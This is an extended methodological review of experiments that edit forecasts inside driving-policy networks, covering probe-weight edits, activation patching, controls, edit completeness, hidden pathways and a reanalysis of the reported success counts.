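
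If *k* is the chosen cell for horizon *t*, one term in the sum is the dot product of *w*ₗᵗ with itself. That term is always positive, so the edit normally raises the cell's score. The edit also changes the scores of other cells, unless their weights are at right angles to the added ones. A neighbouring cell may have similar weights, and then its score rises too.

The driving test and the Sokoban experiment measure different things. Bush and colleagues edited the agent throughout a level and counted a success only when its moves solved the level by the intended route. Jeon and colleagues use a second probe to measure the change in the decoded plan, so the edited policy does not have to drive the vehicle.

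The ego probe is also coarse, since each cell is 12.5 metres square. Braking at 1 metre per second squared for four seconds leaves a car 8 metres behind where it would otherwise have been, so a plan with this much extra braking may still end in the same cell.

### A worked example

Suppose a vehicle's vector has only two numbers, *g*ₒ = (1.0, 0.2), and the probe covers a single horizon with two possible answers. The weights are (1, 0) for "stays in lane" and (0, 1) for "cuts in", with no constants. The scores are then 1.0 and 0.2, so the probe reads the forecast as "stays in lane", but the vehicle is actually about to cut in.

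To correct the forecast with α = 1.2, the tester adds 1.2 × (0, 1) to the vector, which becomes (1.0, 1.4). The probe's prediction changes to "cuts in", whose probability rises from about 31% to 60%.

Suppose two planners use this vector, and each slows the ego vehicle when its "slow down" score is above zero. Planner A's score is twice the second number minus 1. Planner B's score is −0.6 times the first number, so it does not depend on the second number.

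| | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle's vector | (1.0, 0.2) | (1.0, 1.4) |
| Probe score for "stays in lane" | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Probe score for "cuts in" | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Planner A's "slow down" score | −0.6 | 1.8 |
| Planner B's "slow down" score | −0.6 | −0.6 |

Before the edit, both planners have the same score and neither slows. The forecast that the probe reads from the vector is the same for both planners, before and after the edit. Only planner A responds to the correction, so only it depends on the part of the forecast that the tester changed.

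### The mistaken forecast is still there

In the table, the score for "stays in lane" is 1.0 both before and after the edit, because the formula adds the correct label without erasing the wrong one. The edited vector therefore encodes two incompatible futures fairly strongly. A network may never produce such a vector in normal driving.

Adding only the correct label can be too weak a correction to reveal that a plan depends on the forecast. Suppose planner C's "slow down" score is the second number minus 1.5 times the first, so that evidence of staying in lane counts against slowing. Adding the correct label raises the score from −1.3 to −0.1, and planner C still doesn't slow. If the tester also reduces the first number to 0.2, by subtracting 0.8 times the "stays in lane" weights, the score becomes 1.1 and planner C slows, which shows that its plan does depend on the forecast.

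The Sokoban edits partly avoided this problem because the "never" vectors weakened the old route while the direction vector promoted the new one. When Bush and colleagues left out the "never" vectors, success rates fell, much more for the agent's route than for the box's. Jeon and colleagues' formula has no equivalent of the "never" vectors, so a plan that stays the same after their edit could mean that the planner does not use the forecast, or that it still responds to the old one.

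*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) calls an edit complete if it fully replaces the old value of the property the tester wants to change, and selective if it leaves other properties alone. The paper measures both by checking the edited representation with additional probes, called validation probes. In driving, one validation probe could check that the edited vector encodes the correct future cell and no longer encodes the mistaken one. Others could check that the vector still encodes the car's present position, speed and size as before.

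Selectivity is a particular concern for short forecasts because where a car will be in one second depends largely on where it is now. The weights for a future cell therefore probably overlap with whatever encodes the present position, and adding them may move the car in the network's representation of the present as well as in its forecast. A more thorough edit can make this worse. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024), a review, describes a trade-off in which more powerful interventions may be more complete but may also cause more "collateral damage" to other properties.

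Controls help to show whether a network is responding to the content of an edit or to the damage the edit does. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026), which studies networks that simulate an environment, requires an edit to have a different effect from no edit, a random edit and an edit towards the wrong target.

Bush and colleagues used random vectors, which test whether any edit of the same size would have worked. But in 128 dimensions, a random vector is nearly at right angles to almost any given set of probe weights, so it hardly changes the forecast. The random-label control, which Jeon and colleagues illustrate in a few scenes, uses real probe weights for an arbitrary cell. It changes the forecast to a specific but wrong one, so it better tests whether the content of the correction matters.

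### Choosing the layer, strength, horizon and vehicle

The edit has to come after the network has formed a forecast but early enough for later layers to use the corrected version. Jeon and colleagues edit the earlier attention layer, where their probes decode surrounding vehicles' future positions most accurately, and decode the plan from a later one. The reinforcement-learning policy merges information about all the vehicles early, so it has no late probe for surrounding vehicles, and a tester who wants to edit one vehicle's forecast has to do so before the merge.

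Even an early edit may not correct every copy of the forecast. In the behaviour-cloning policy, the first attention layer already mixes information between vehicles. By the time the tester edits *o*'s vector, the ego vehicle's vector may contain traces of the mistaken forecast, and the edit does not remove them.

Probe accuracy is an imperfect guide to the best layer to edit. Bush and colleagues repeated their experiments on a Sokoban agent with nine layers. Probes for box pushes were slightly more accurate in layer 8 than in layer 6, but edits to the box's route worked much better in layer 6. Bush and colleagues suggest that several layers represent the agent's plans for the boxes but only layer 6 alters them. In a differently designed agent with a stack of 24 processing blocks, edits were very successful in the first block even though later blocks gave more accurate probes. A driving study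 that edits only the layer with the most accurate probes could therefore miss a dependence that editing another layer would reveal.

The strength α is just as important. Bush and colleagues found that success fell when α was too low to change the representation or so high that it pushed the agent's activations outside their normal range. Editing more squares along the long route raised the success rate at low strengths and lowered it at high ones. For the nine-layer agent and the 24-block agent, they had to multiply the probe vectors by 4.

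In the worked example, planner A starts to slow once α exceeds 0.3, but the probe's output doesn't switch from "stays in lane" to "cuts in" until α exceeds 0.8. So a tester can't find the right strength just by increasing α until the probe gives the desired output. An unchanged plan at one strength, such as α = 0.2, also doesn't rule out a response at another. Reporting results over a range of strengths, as Bush and colleagues do, is more informative. Jeon and colleagues do not give the value of α they used.

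Averaging over the four horizons also affects the edit's strength. If the weight lists for the four chosen cells were identical, each cell's score would rise by α times the squared length of the list. If the lists were equally long but at right angles to one another, each score would rise by only a quarter as much. The same α can therefore produce a strong edit for one car and a weak edit for another, depending on where the cars are going.

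The evidence is also weaker for the longer horizons. The reinforcement-learning policy trained on 10,000 scenes showed no gain at four seconds, so the probe weights for that horizon may not correspond to anything the policy computes as a forecast, yet they contribute a quarter of the edit. Testers could edit one horizon at a time, which would also show how far ahead a forecast has to reach before it affects the plan.

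The test's result can depend on which vehicle's forecast is corrected. Roelofs and colleagues found that most road users are irrelevant to the ego vehicle's driver, so correcting the forecast for a randomly chosen car would often have no effect on even an ideal planner. Jeon and colleagues instead labelled scenes and selected vehicles whose movements ought to matter. For example, they moved the forecast for the car in front further ahead to make room for the ego vehicle to speed up.

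They sometimes corrected the forecasts for several vehicles at once. In one recovery case, the policy's forecast was completely wrong for one car and slightly wrong for another three and four seconds ahead, and they corrected both. This makes sense if both cars restrict what the ego vehicle can do, but if the plan then changes, it is unclear which correction caused the change. Selecting cases by judgment could also favour scenes where a response seems likely. A fixed rule, such as always correcting the nearest car ahead whose forecast is wrong, would reduce that risk.

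### Copying a vector from another scene

A tester can also replace the whole vector with one the network computed in another scene. Researchers who study language models call this activation patching (an activation is any number a network computes while it runs). *Steering off Course* (2025) also uses the term for adding vectors, but here it means replacement only.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains the procedure. The tester runs the network on one input and saves its activations, then runs it on a different input and overwrites some of the new activations with the saved ones. For the unsignalled cut-in, the saved vector could come from a nearly identical scene in which the other car begins to drift half a second earlier and the network forecasts the cut-in correctly. The tester would then run the network on the scene where the forecast failed, replace the other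 car's vector with the saved one, and let the remaining layers run.

Copying the vector from the successful scene into the failed one tests whether it is sufficient to restore good behaviour. The tester can also copy the failed scene's vector into the successful scene. If the plan gets worse, the original vector was necessary for the good plan.

*Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026), a study of a network that makes predictions from tables of data, measures restoration with a simple score. Applied to driving plans, it is

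restoration = (patched plan − failed plan) / (successful plan − failed plan)

A score of 1 means the copied vector fully restored the successful plan, and 0 means it had no effect. In the invented indicator-light model from the first section, the successful plan is −3 and the failed plan is 0. Copying only the forecast from the signalled scene into the unsignalled one gives scores of 1 for the chain, 0 for the fork and about 0.67 for the mixture. The score becomes unreliable when the two original plans are almost the same, because the denominator is then close to zero.

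Patching avoids some of the weaknesses of the additive method. It needs neither a probe nor a value for α, it copies a vector that the network itself produced, and it removes the old forecast. If the vector from the successful scene were (0.1, 1.3), planner C's score would rise from −1.3 to 1.15, and the planner would slow without further adjustment.

The disadvantage of patching is that it copies everything else in the vector along with the forecast. If the other car is half a metre closer to the lane marking in the successful scene, the copied vector contains that position too, and the planner may brake because the car already appears closer. Adding probe weights is at least meant to change only the forecast. With patching, the tester has to isolate the forecast by choosing two scenes that differ only in the forecast, and such a pair is hard to find because the network computes the forecast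 from what is visible in the scene.

How the pair is created can also affect the result. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that different ways of altering the input and measuring the output could lead to different conclusions about the same network. It also gives tentative evidence that some alterations make a network behave abnormally. Those experiments used language models with up to 6 billion parameters, but the concern also applies to driving. A scene with random noise in the other car's coordinates would be a poor partner for a real one. A small, physically possible change in the car's recent motion would be better. Ideally, the tester would also run a comparison, copying the vector from a scene where the car is equally close to the marking but then stays in its lane.

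## What happened to the plans when forecasts were changed

Jeon and colleagues edited forecasts in all three models. For each model, they labelled 100 validation scenes and dropped the unsuitable ones, such as those with very short trajectories or no other vehicle. This left 59 cases for the behaviour-cloning policy, 58 for the reinforcement-learning policy and 64 for SMART. In each case, they changed the forecast for one or more surrounding vehicles and compared the ego probe's reading of the plan before and after the edit.

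Only 34 of the 181 cases were recovery tests, which correct a mistaken forecast, and the other 147 were adaptiveness tests. The success counts for each model in the table come from Jeon and colleagues, and the percentages and last column are calculated from those counts.

| | Behaviour cloning | Reinforcement learning | SMART | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery | 8 of 16 (50%) | 5 of 5 (100%) | 7 of 13 (54%) | 20 of 34 (59%) |
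| Adaptiveness | 28 of 43 (65%) | 32 of 53 (60%) | 33 of 51 (65%) | 93 of 147 (63%) |
| Both tests | 36 of 59 (61%) | 37 of 58 (64%) | 40 of 64 (63%) | 113 of 181 (62%) |

### How often a corrected forecast helped

Correcting the forecast improved the plan in 20 of 34 cases, or 59%. These counts give a 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion estimated from a small sample, of about 42% to 74%. The interval assumes that the cases are a random sample, but Jeon and colleagues selected vehicles whose movements ought to matter, so the rate for all mistaken forecasts could lie outside this range.

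Of the 34 corrections, 14 failed, and for the behaviour-cloning policy, successes and failures were equally common. The statement in the paper's abstract that "correcting mistaken predictions improves ego planning toward safer trajectories" could easily be read to mean that a correction normally helps. The introduction makes a stronger claim, that the models respond "reliably" to correct forecasts. The results section's wording, that recovery interventions "often" restore a more appropriate plan, fits the counts better.

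The reinforcement-learning policy's perfect score comes from five cases, too few to show that it uses corrected forecasts better than the other two models. The score's Wilson interval extends down to 57%. If recovery were equally likely in all three models, the 20 successes among the 34 cases would include all five of this policy's cases about 6% of the time. Jeon and colleagues don't explain why this policy had so few recovery cases. It may have produced fewer bad plans, since it collided much less often than the behaviour-cloning policy.

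The adaptiveness results are less uncertain because there are more of them. The overall rate of 63% has an interval of about 55% to 71%, and the three models differ by only five percentage points.

### Changing lanes, speeding up and slowing down

Jeon and colleagues also sorted cases by the manoeuvre they expected from the ego vehicle. For the behaviour-cloning and reinforcement-learning policies, the counts across manoeuvres add up exactly to the adaptiveness totals, so the breakdown apparently leaves out the recovery cases.

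| Expected change of plan | Behaviour cloning | Reinforcement learning | SMART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change route | 20 of 23 (87%) | 12 of 21 (57%) | 13 of 23 (57%) |
| Speed up | 4 of 15 (27%) | 11 of 16 (69%) | 13 of 18 (72%) |
| Slow down | 4 of 5 (80%) | 9 of 16 (56%) | 8 of 9 (89%) |
| Sum of the rows | 28 of 43 | 32 of 53 | 34 of 50 |

SMART's rows don't match its other table, which has 33 successes in 51 adaptiveness cases. Leaving out one case would explain the smaller total but not the extra success, so there must be at least one other error. The captions of the behaviour-cloning policy's two tables also appear to be swapped. These errors barely affect the percentages, but they suggest that nobody checked the counts very carefully.

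The behaviour-cloning policy's weakness at speeding up is the clearest pattern in the data. It succeeded in 4 of 15 speeding-up cases, compared with 24 of 28 for the other two manoeuvres combined. If the manoeuvre made no difference, the probability of a gap at least this large in the same direction would be about 0.0002, calculated from these figures with Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small tables of counts.

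A failure to speed up is less clearly a fault. In some speed-up cases, Jeon and colleagues moved the forecast for the cars in front further ahead, to leave room for the ego vehicle to accelerate. In others, they changed the forecast so that the cars behind approached faster. A gap ahead allows a driver to speed up but doesn't require it, and when a car approaches quickly from behind, its driver is usually the one who has to slow down. A policy that copied human drivers could reasonably keep its speed in both situations.

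Training rewards the reinforcement-learning policy for reaching its destination, which favours using a gap. But SMART also learned from recorded human driving, and its plan sped up in 13 of 18 cases, so imitation alone can't explain the difference. The behaviour-cloning policy might instead have learned to repeat its own recent speed, as some policies in the causal-confusion studies did. If so, it should also have tended not to slow down. It slowed in four of five cases, but five cases are too few to be conclusive.

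The speed-up cases also test adaptiveness only in a loose sense, because the test is meant to create a conflict for the plan to avoid, and there is no conflict when the car in front moves further ahead.

Without the speed-up cases, the adaptiveness tests are closer to a test of collision avoidance. The three models succeeded in 66 of the 97 remaining cases, or 68%. Jeon and colleagues conclude that the models' planning is "already sufficiently robust to support collision avoidance". This is hard to square with a failure rate of about a third, especially since each success was a change in a decoded plan, not a collision avoided in simulation.

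The two tests aren't sharply separated either. In two of the adaptiveness examples for the reinforcement-learning policy, the original forecasts were implausible, and the edit made them more realistic. The policy's planned speed then dropped. These cases resemble recovery tests, although the forecast Jeon and colleagues wrote in was only plausible, not necessarily what the other car did.

### Four edited scenes

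The paper opens with an example of a successful recovery. The ego vehicle is driving straight ahead with another car alongside it on the left. The model's original forecast for that car was wrong, and the decoded plan curved away from the ego vehicle's recorded path after the first second. When Jeon and colleagues corrected the forecast, the plan moved back towards the straight path.

In another successful recovery, the reinforcement-learning policy's forecast for the car in front was completely wrong, and its plan ran off the road two seconds ahead. With the forecast corrected, the plan no longer left the road at that point. The edit changed only the vector for the car in front, not the one for the road, so the policy already had the map information it needed to plan to stay on the road. The mistaken forecast seems to have caused the error in the original plan.

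In one example with the behaviour-cloning policy, Jeon and colleagues moved the forecasts of several cars that could affect the ego vehicle's path. They expected the ego vehicle to speed up once the cars ahead were further away, but the ego probe kept predicting the same cell. The plan may not depend on those forecasts, or the policy may have planned a speed increase too small to reach the next 12.5-metre cell.

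In one scene, SMART's forecasts for other vehicles were completely wrong. When Jeon and colleagues changed one forecast so that the vehicle moved in the correct direction, the plan for the ego vehicle got worse and turned the wrong way. The same thing happened in a second SMART scene.

Jeon and colleagues class both the unchanged plan and the wrong turn as failures, but the two have different implications. An unchanged plan gives no sign that the plan depends on the forecast. A wrong turn shows that the plan depends on the vector that was supposed to hold the forecast, even though the correction didn't help. SMART may use the forecast badly, or the edit may have damaged other information in the vector.

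The main text reports that the plan "changes" in 36, 37 and 40 cases for the three models, which are also the numbers of successes. But the plan also changed in the two SMART scenes that the paper illustrates as failures. If those scenes are among the 64 counted cases, SMART's plan changed more than 40 times, and the table understates how often an edit affected the plan. The table also doesn't separate edits that did nothing from edits that did harm.

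### The random-label control

In a recovery test, the original plan is already bad, so almost any disturbance could improve it. Jeon and colleagues compare the correct forecast with an arbitrary one in five scenes: two with the behaviour-cloning policy, two with the reinforcement-learning policy and one with SMART.

| Model | Plan after the correct forecast | Plan after a random one |
|---|---|---|
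| Behaviour cloning | Speeds up slightly | Same as before any edit |
| Behaviour cloning | Changes in line with the corrected forecast | Tends to stay in the same cell for longer |
| Reinforcement learning | Stays at the destination, with the other car following behind | Same as before any edit |
| Reinforcement learning | No longer leaves the road two seconds ahead | Heads for the wrong destination by four seconds |
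| SMART | Recovers | Becomes corrupted and zigzags |

The random forecast did not clearly have the same effect as the correct one in any of the five scenes. In two it had no effect, so the models weren't simply reacting to interference. This is the paper's best evidence that the content of the correction matters. The SMART scene also shows that a bad edit can completely ruin a plan, which makes it more plausible that damage from the edit caused the two wrong turns.

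However, Jeon and colleagues chose these five scenes from the recoveries that had worked. They don't report how often random labels succeeded across all 34 recovery cases, which could change how to interpret the correct labels' 20 successes. In Sokoban, random vectors sent the agent along the long route about 30% of the time. At that rate, random labels would restore the plan in about 10 of the 34 driving cases, and 20 successes would be clearly better. If random labels worked half the time, they would succeed in 17 cases, and the correct labels would have almost no advantage.

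Bush and colleagues ran their control on whole sets of levels. Jeon and colleagues could do the same with the cases they have already labelled, ideally using several random labels for each. They could also run the control on the adaptiveness cases, for which they show no random labels.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) offers a comparable control for changes to a driving model's input. It removes a pedestrian from what six driving policies observe and measures how far each planned trajectory moves. It then changes the lighting instead, which is a large edit that shouldn't alter the correct plan, and measures the movement again. If a policy uses the pedestrian and ignores the lighting, its trajectory should move much more when the pedestrian is removed than when the lighting changes.

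The study also checks its edits with an object detector separate from the driving policies. The detector found the pedestrian in 100% of the original images, 8.5% of those with the pedestrian removed and 89.9% of those with altered lighting, so the removal usually worked and the lighting change usually left the pedestrian visible. Jeon and colleagues report no equivalent check that their edits replaced the old forecast and left the rest of the vector unchanged.

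### What counted as a success

Jeon and colleagues give no explicit criterion for success. They describe the aim of a recovery test as a plan that is safer or closer to the recorded path. These two goals can conflict, since a plan that brakes hard may be safer but further from the path the human driver took. The ego probe also makes predictions for one, two, three and four seconds ahead, and it isn't clear how many of these had to improve for a test to count as a success, or whether any could get worse.

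The examples suggest that a small change in the plan could count as a successful recovery. In one, the ego vehicle planned to go slightly faster than before. Someone had to decide that this was an improvement, and Jeon and colleagues don't say who made these decisions or whether that person knew which forecast had been correct.

It would be easy to write a mechanical rule that, for example, counts a recovery as a success if the probability of the ego vehicle's correct cell, averaged over the four horizons, increases. Because the probe outputs a probability for every cell, this rule would also count changes too small to move the most likely position into a new cell.

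Jeon and colleagues also don't report the value of α, the strength of the edit, or say whether it was the same in every case. If they raised it in each scene until the plan responded, the success rates would be higher than with a fixed value.

The paper also doesn't specify which versions of the behaviour-cloning and reinforcement-learning policies were edited, although each was trained on several amounts of data. The intervention results aren't broken down by training-set size, so readers can't tell whether plans depend more on forecasts as the training set grows. The counts have no error bars, although according to the paper's checklist all its experiments do.

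### Good plans with wrong forecasts

Jeon and colleagues noticed that plans sometimes stayed close to the recorded path even when the forecasts for surrounding vehicles were imperfect. They suggest that good planning doesn't always require precise forecasts.

This is plausible. The other car may have been too far away to matter, or the mistake too small. The plan may have followed from something else in the scene, such as the shape of the road. The network's forecast may also have been better than it looked, because the probes that read these forecasts were often wrong.

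Recovery tests leave out scenes in which the forecast was wrong but the plan was good, so the 59% applies only to scenes in which both were poor. It doesn't measure how often a mistaken forecast leads to a bad plan. Estimating that would require a count of the excluded scenes, and Jeon and colleagues don't give one.

### Earlier work and replication

The experiment grew out of a 2025 workshop paper by the same four researchers, *Interpreting the Planning and Reasoning Ability of Imitation Learning in Autonomous Driving*. In it, Jeon, Kim and colleagues probed a similar behaviour-cloning policy trained on up to 10,000 scenes. They found that future positions became easier to read as the training set grew, but they didn't edit any forecasts. They argued that effective planning should involve adapting to the predicted paths of surrounding vehicles, and said they intended to study this with interventions.

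As of October 2026, the 2026 paper appears to have no later version and no independent replication. According to its checklist, the code and data will be released upon publication. Other researchers could then use them to repeat the edits at several values of α, apply a fixed criterion for success and run the random-label control on every case.

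## What these tests do and do not establish

Jeon and colleagues conclude that forecasts causally affect planning. When they corrected mistaken forecasts, the ego probe's reading of the plan improved in 20 of 34 cases. Their conclusion assumes that the ego probe reflects what the vehicle would actually do, that the edit changes the forecast without changing what the network encodes about the other car's present position, and that the edit's effect passes through computations the network uses in normal driving. Testers can check each assumption, mostly with methods developed for language models.

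### The decoded plan and the actual driving

Jeon and colleagues write that their corrections "reduce collisions in the internal representations". A collision here means that the ego probe and the surrounding-vehicle probe output the same cell for the same moment, and no vehicle moves, even in simulation.

Like any linear probe, the ego probe may decode information that has no effect on the network's choice of action. In the behaviour-cloning policy, the last stage turns the final representation into a mixture of six bell curves over the next action, which covers a tenth of a second. If an edit to the representation changes the ego probe's output but not this stage's, the decoded plan changes but the vehicle drives exactly as before.

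The easiest control is to run the edited network to the end and record its output. For the two driving policies, the tester would check whether braking or steering became more probable. SMART outputs trajectories, so the tester could measure, without an ego probe, how many metres the ego vehicle's trajectory moved.

A change in one action may be too small to judge. A fuller control experiment would correct the forecast at every step for several seconds while the policy drives in simulation, and record collisions, departures from the road and the distance to the other car. Jeon and colleagues already ran both policies in a simulator for their other experiments, so this would need little new equipment.

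The decoded plan is still worth taking seriously. The behaviour-cloning policy's ego probes are far more accurate than its surrounding-vehicle probes, and they read a layer close to the output. In Sokoban, edits made with the same kind of probe changed the agent's actual moves. A large change in the decoded plan would therefore probably affect the driving, but nobody has measured how often it does.

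### A short cut from the edit to the ego probe

An edit to another car's vector reaches the ego vehicle's representation through attention layers. In simplified form, an attention layer multiplies each vehicle's vector by a fixed matrix *V* and adds a weighted sum of the results to the ego vehicle's vector. Suppose the tester adds α*w* to the other car's vector, and the layer gives that car a weight of *a*. If the weights don't change, the ego probe's score for cell *k* changes by

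α *a* (*u*ₖ · *Vw*)

where *u*ₖ is the ego probe's list of weights for that cell. The probe may therefore be reading a copy of the label that the tester has just written in, before the network has used that label to choose a manoeuvre.

Such a copy could even look like collision avoidance. Two vehicles can't be in the same place at the same time, so evidence that another car will be in a cell is weak evidence that the ego vehicle won't be. An ego probe can learn this from its training data. If the tester writes in a forecast that puts the other car on the ego vehicle's path, the probe may lower its score for that cell, and the decoded plan will seem to avoid the other car even if the policy would drive straight on. The grid's large cells weaken this effect, because two cars can easily share a cell 12.5 metres wide.

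*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* describes a measure from Hewitt and Liang's (2019) work on language models, which compares a probe for a real property with a probe for a nonsense property. If the two do almost equally well, much of the real probe's accuracy comes from the probe's own ability to learn. A driving study could use a similar control by training ego probes on a randomly initialised network with the same architecture as the driving model. That network has learned nothing about driving, so if an edit still produces apparent avoidance, the effect comes from the probe.

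Recording the network's output also avoids the short cut, because the ego probe plays no part in choosing the action. But a policy could still go directly from forecast to output, braking whenever a certain combination of numbers encodes "will be in front", without comparing alternatives. Its plan would depend causally on the forecast, because changing the forecast alone would change the plan, but it would not be planning as Bush and colleagues define it. A successful recovery test therefore supports the claim of causal dependence but isn't enough to show planning of that kind.

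### Present position or future position

The weights for a future cell probably overlap with whatever encodes the car's present position, so adding them may change the encoded present position as well as the forecast. If the network then encodes a car alongside as already in front, even a policy that makes no forecasts would brake.

Longer horizons separate the two better. At 36 kilometres per hour, a car travels 10 metres in one second, less than the width of a grid cell, and 40 metres in four seconds. But Jeon and colleagues' edit averages the weights for all four horizons, so it always includes some of the one-second direction.

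The control is to hold the present position fixed. The tester trains linear probes for the car's present position, puts their weights in the columns of a matrix *P*, and removes from the edit *w* everything that those probes can detect:

*w*⊥ = *w* − *P*(*P*ᵀ*P*)⁻¹*P*ᵀ*w*

The remainder, *w*⊥, is at right angles to every column of *P*, so adding any multiple of it leaves the present-position scores unchanged. Suppose the only present-position direction is (1, 0) and the forecast direction is (0.6, 0.8). Adding 1.2 times the forecast direction raises the present-position score by 0.72 and the forecast score by 1.2. After the projection, the edit direction is (0, 0.8). Adding 1.2 times this leaves the present-position score unchanged but raises the forecast score by only about 0.77.

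If the present-position probe has one column for each of the 64 cells, projecting out those columns could remove up to half of the vector's 128 dimensions. A probe with two columns, which predict the car's coordinates in metres, would remove at most two dimensions and would also detect shifts too small to cross a cell boundary.

A separate validation probe should then check the present position again, and its training data must be chosen carefully. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* warns that when two properties are correlated, a probe for one may partly rely on the other. The study used sentences with phrases such as "the boy with the keys". The subject and the nearest noun in such sentences often agree in number, so the study selected training examples to make the two numbers independent. A driving study could do the same for present and future cells at long horizons, but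 could hardly do so at one second.

This control may be too strict. A network might encode only each car's position and velocity, then compute the consequences in later layers. If the tester held position, speed and heading fixed, no forecast would be left to edit, even though the policy might anticipate other cars quite well. That result would still be useful, because it would mean that the plan depends on the car's present state and that the edited layer contains no separate forecast to correct.

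It's also unclear what the two driving policies receive as input. Jeon and colleagues' table of input features lists each surrounding vehicle's speed, size, collision state and "relative goal coordinates", but not its present position. This may be a labelling mistake, because a policy could hardly avoid other cars without their positions. If the policies do receive other cars' destinations, the probe weights for a future cell may partly encode a destination the network was given and did not have to forecast. Readers should be able to check this in the code once it is public.

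### Edits outside the network's normal range

A successful edit may also work by a route that the network never uses in normal driving. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily an edit produces an unnatural representation. If all natural vectors lie within a circle of radius *r*, combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of another can produce a vector as far as 1.41*r* from the centre. Grant, Han and colleagues also found unnatural representations with three common intervention methods, including one that adds the average difference between two classes of input, which is similar to adding probe weights.

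Grant and colleagues call the departure harmless if later layers ignore it, and "pernicious" if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that stays inactive on natural inputs. They illustrate the second case with a tiny network with three intermediate units. Natural inputs from class A activate the first or the second unit, and inputs from class B activate none. Adding the average difference between the classes to two class B vectors makes the network classify both as A. One vector now activates the first unit, as a real member of class A can, and the other activates the third unit, which no natural input does. Because the network classifies both as A, its output alone doesn't show whether the change activated a hidden pathway.

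Editing a driving policy's forecast to include a cut-in could make the policy brake through units that no real cut-in would activate. The plan would then depend on the edited vector, but this would be little evidence of how the policy responds to its own forecasts.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a related illusion in patching. A driving network might contain one number that tracks the forecast but has no effect on later layers, a second that could affect later layers but never varies in normal traffic, and a third that the plan actually uses. Patching along a direction that combines the first two can change the plan as much as patching the third. The paper's main check removes the part of the direction that has no effect on later layers and patches with what remains. If the plan changes about as much as before, that is evidence against the illusion. A second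 check is whether the remaining part varies much across natural examples or stays nearly constant.

**How much of this applies to probe weights?** The danger seems greatest when researchers train the edit to change the output, as in distributed alignment search. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) examine why a direction learned this way often changes a language model's output more than replacing the entire vector does. In one sentiment task, the learned direction moved the answer three times as far as switching the whole input did. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of separate parts of a vector add up to the effect of the whole, so a part can exceed the whole only if the rest pushes the output the other way. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained the direction to produce a target effect instead of the largest possible one.

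Jeon and colleagues trained their probes to predict positions, not to change the plan, so training them doesn't cause this kind of inflation. It can still arise if a tester chooses the edit's strength, layer or test cases by how well the plan responds. The patching illusion is also less likely, because a trained probe is unlikely to put much weight on a number that never varies in the training data.

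Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested ways of detecting hidden pathways. They planted such pathways in four language models and ran about 1.4 million interventions, so they knew which successes depended on the planted pathways. They scored each detection method by how often it ranked a success that used a planted pathway as more suspicious than a genuine one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

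A driving study can't rule out a hidden pathway just by showing that its edited vectors lie close to natural ones. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", two measures of this distance scored only 0.21 to 0.46, so edits that succeeded through planted pathways tended to lie closer to natural vectors than genuine successes did.

A better method forces later units back into the range they have in natural runs with the same output, then measures how much of the decision disappears. It scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual units outside their usual range. When every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. A variant that also compares combinations of units did better in most of those cases.

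Liu and Chen also provide the best reply to worries about hidden pathways. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of the successes from standard interventions seemed to depend on out-of-range activity, and at most 0.2% did for edits that add an average difference. Wu and colleagues had earlier disputed that the patching illusion is common in practice. But the same test detected at most 2.6% of the successes that used planted in-range pathways. It also examined only ordinary neurons at the last word, not attention, which carries an edit from one vehicle to another in a driving network.

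Another of their results is relevant to the present-position control. When they barred the search from the directions that carried most of the signal, about 30% of its successes in one model and task looked suspicious. Removing the present-position component from a forecast edit also moves the edit away from the main signal, although it involves no search for an effective direction. The cleaner edit may therefore be less natural, so testers should run the edit both with and without that component.

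Two easy controls are to vary the correction strength α and to add random vectors of the same length. A sensible reference value for α is the one at which a validation probe gives the correct cell about the same probability as in natural scenes where the network forecasts that cell without correction. Improvement in the plan near this value is good evidence that the plan depends on the forecast, but improvement only at several times this value may come through a route that the network doesn't normally use.

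A random vector may hardly affect the output, so a stricter comparison would instead use the difference between two real vehicles' vectors, scaled to the same length as the edit. This disturbs the model in directions that vary in ordinary traffic. Grant and colleagues also recommend repeating an intervention in other contexts, because an edit that seems harmless in one can change the output in another. A tester could apply the same forecast edit on an empty road, in dense traffic and near a junction.

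Another comparison is to copy the whole vector from a scene in which the car really does cut in. If adding the probe weights makes the ego vehicle brake much harder than copying that vector does, the extra braking probably comes from that edit itself.

### When the plan does not recover

Fourteen corrections failed to improve the plan. It would be a mistake to count them as 14 plans that don't depend on forecasts.

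To begin with, the edit may not have replaced the forecast. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* measures an edit's completeness as

completeness = 1 − δ(*P*after, *P*target)

where *P*after is the validation probe's output after the edit, *P*target is the output that a perfect edit would produce, and δ is half the sum of the absolute differences between them. A perfect correction would give the correct cell a probability of 1, so here completeness is simply the probability that the validation probe assigns to the correct cell. In the earlier worked example, the edit raised the probability of "cuts in" from 31% to 60%. If a validation probe agreed, the completeness would be 0.60.

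The paper compared several editing methods on BERT, a language model, and found none that was reliable in every layer. Linear edits worked better in later layers, and nonlinear edits in early and intermediate ones. Jeon and colleagues used a linear edit in an early layer. A small driving policy may well behave differently from BERT, but the result is a good reason to measure whether an edit is complete instead of assuming it. The paper also found that more reliable edits changed BERT's behaviour more, so a weak edit could easily make a property look unused.

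Better edits are possible, at least for language. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports perfect completeness for a newer method on a set of grammatical tasks. But choosing among 64 cells at four horizons is harder than switching a noun from singular to plural.

A second explanation is that the forecast was never wrong. The surrounding-vehicle probes are often wrong, so a mistaken reading may be the probe's error. The network might contain the correct forecast in a form that the probe can't read. The "correction" would then add information that was already there, and the plan would not be expected to change. Such errors would probably lower the recovery rate more than raise it. To reduce them, a tester could use only cases in which a second probe, of a different type and trained on different scenes, also reads out a wrong forecast.

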